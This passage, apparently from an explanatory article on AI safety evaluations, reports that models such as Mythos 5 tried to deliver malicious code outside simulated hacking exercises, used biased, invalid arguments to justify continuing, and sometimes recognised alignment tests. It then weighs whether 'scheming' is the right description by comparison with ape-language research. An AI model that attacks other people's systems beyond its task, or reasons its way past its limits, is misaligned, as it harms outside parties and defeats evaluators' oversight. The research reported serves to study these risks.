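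They also propose that the model engaged in "motivated reasoning", meaning that its need for a particular conclusion to continue the task influenced how it treated the evidence. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. A human programmer who used such an assistant would have the same file, so the file doesn't indicate whether the maintainer was a human or an AI. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument. Mythos 5 used them more than any other model they compared, including less capable ones from Anthropic. Every such argument supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, whereas mistakes caused by a lack of ability should go in both directions.

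A third possibility is that the model recognised that the replay was a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues looked for signs of this in a separate set of 100 simulated hacking exercises. In fewer than 10% of runs, Mythos 5 concluded in its written reasoning that the results it received were fabricated, so this probably doesn't explain most of its attacks. GPT-6 Astra reached that conclusion in 89% of runs, which makes its results much harder to interpret.

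Eight models took part in the same exercises. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise and, when it didn't try, the main reason found in its written reasoning.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main stated reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
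| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both have perfect scores, but GPT-5.5 might well attack if the obstacles were smaller. This inference relies on the models' written reasoning, which may not match what produced their behaviour.

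Opus 5.5's score is ambiguous for another reason. Anthropic's newer models mentioned much more often than Mythos 5 that they might be in a test of their alignment, meaning whether they act as their developers intend. Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether the newer models had learned to respect other people's systems or to recognise this kind of test.

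### The lesson of the signing apes

All these explanations attribute something like a motive to a language model, and researchers have gone wrong in a similar way before. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), also at AISI, compare research on AI "scheming" with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. By scheming they mean covertly and strategically pursuing goals that conflict with what people intended. They find that the ape research attributed human traits to the animals too readily, relied too much on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory.

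In one anecdote, the chimpanzee Washoe signed "water" and then "bird" near a swan. She might have invented a name for the swan, or signed about the water and then the bird. In 1979 Herbert Terrace and colleagues studied video recordings of another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that many of his signs repeated what his teacher had just signed. Nim was at least partly following cues when he seemed to be making sentences.

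The contrastive experiment avoids much of this criticism. Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking by how a model's behaviour changes with what it has learned about its grader, so the claim doesn't require a human-like desire for approval. They also compare opposite conditions. They acknowledge that their most striking transcripts are hand-picked, but the main result comes from hundreds of runs.

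"Motivated reasoning" is more open to the objection, because the term comes from human psychology and the evidence for it is largely the model's own words. A more cautious description is that Mythos 5's statements about its target were biased towards whatever allowed the task to continue. That is a serious fault, but it isn't scheming. Järviniemi and colleagues think the bias probably served the task the model had been given, and nothing in the replay needs a secret goal to explain it.
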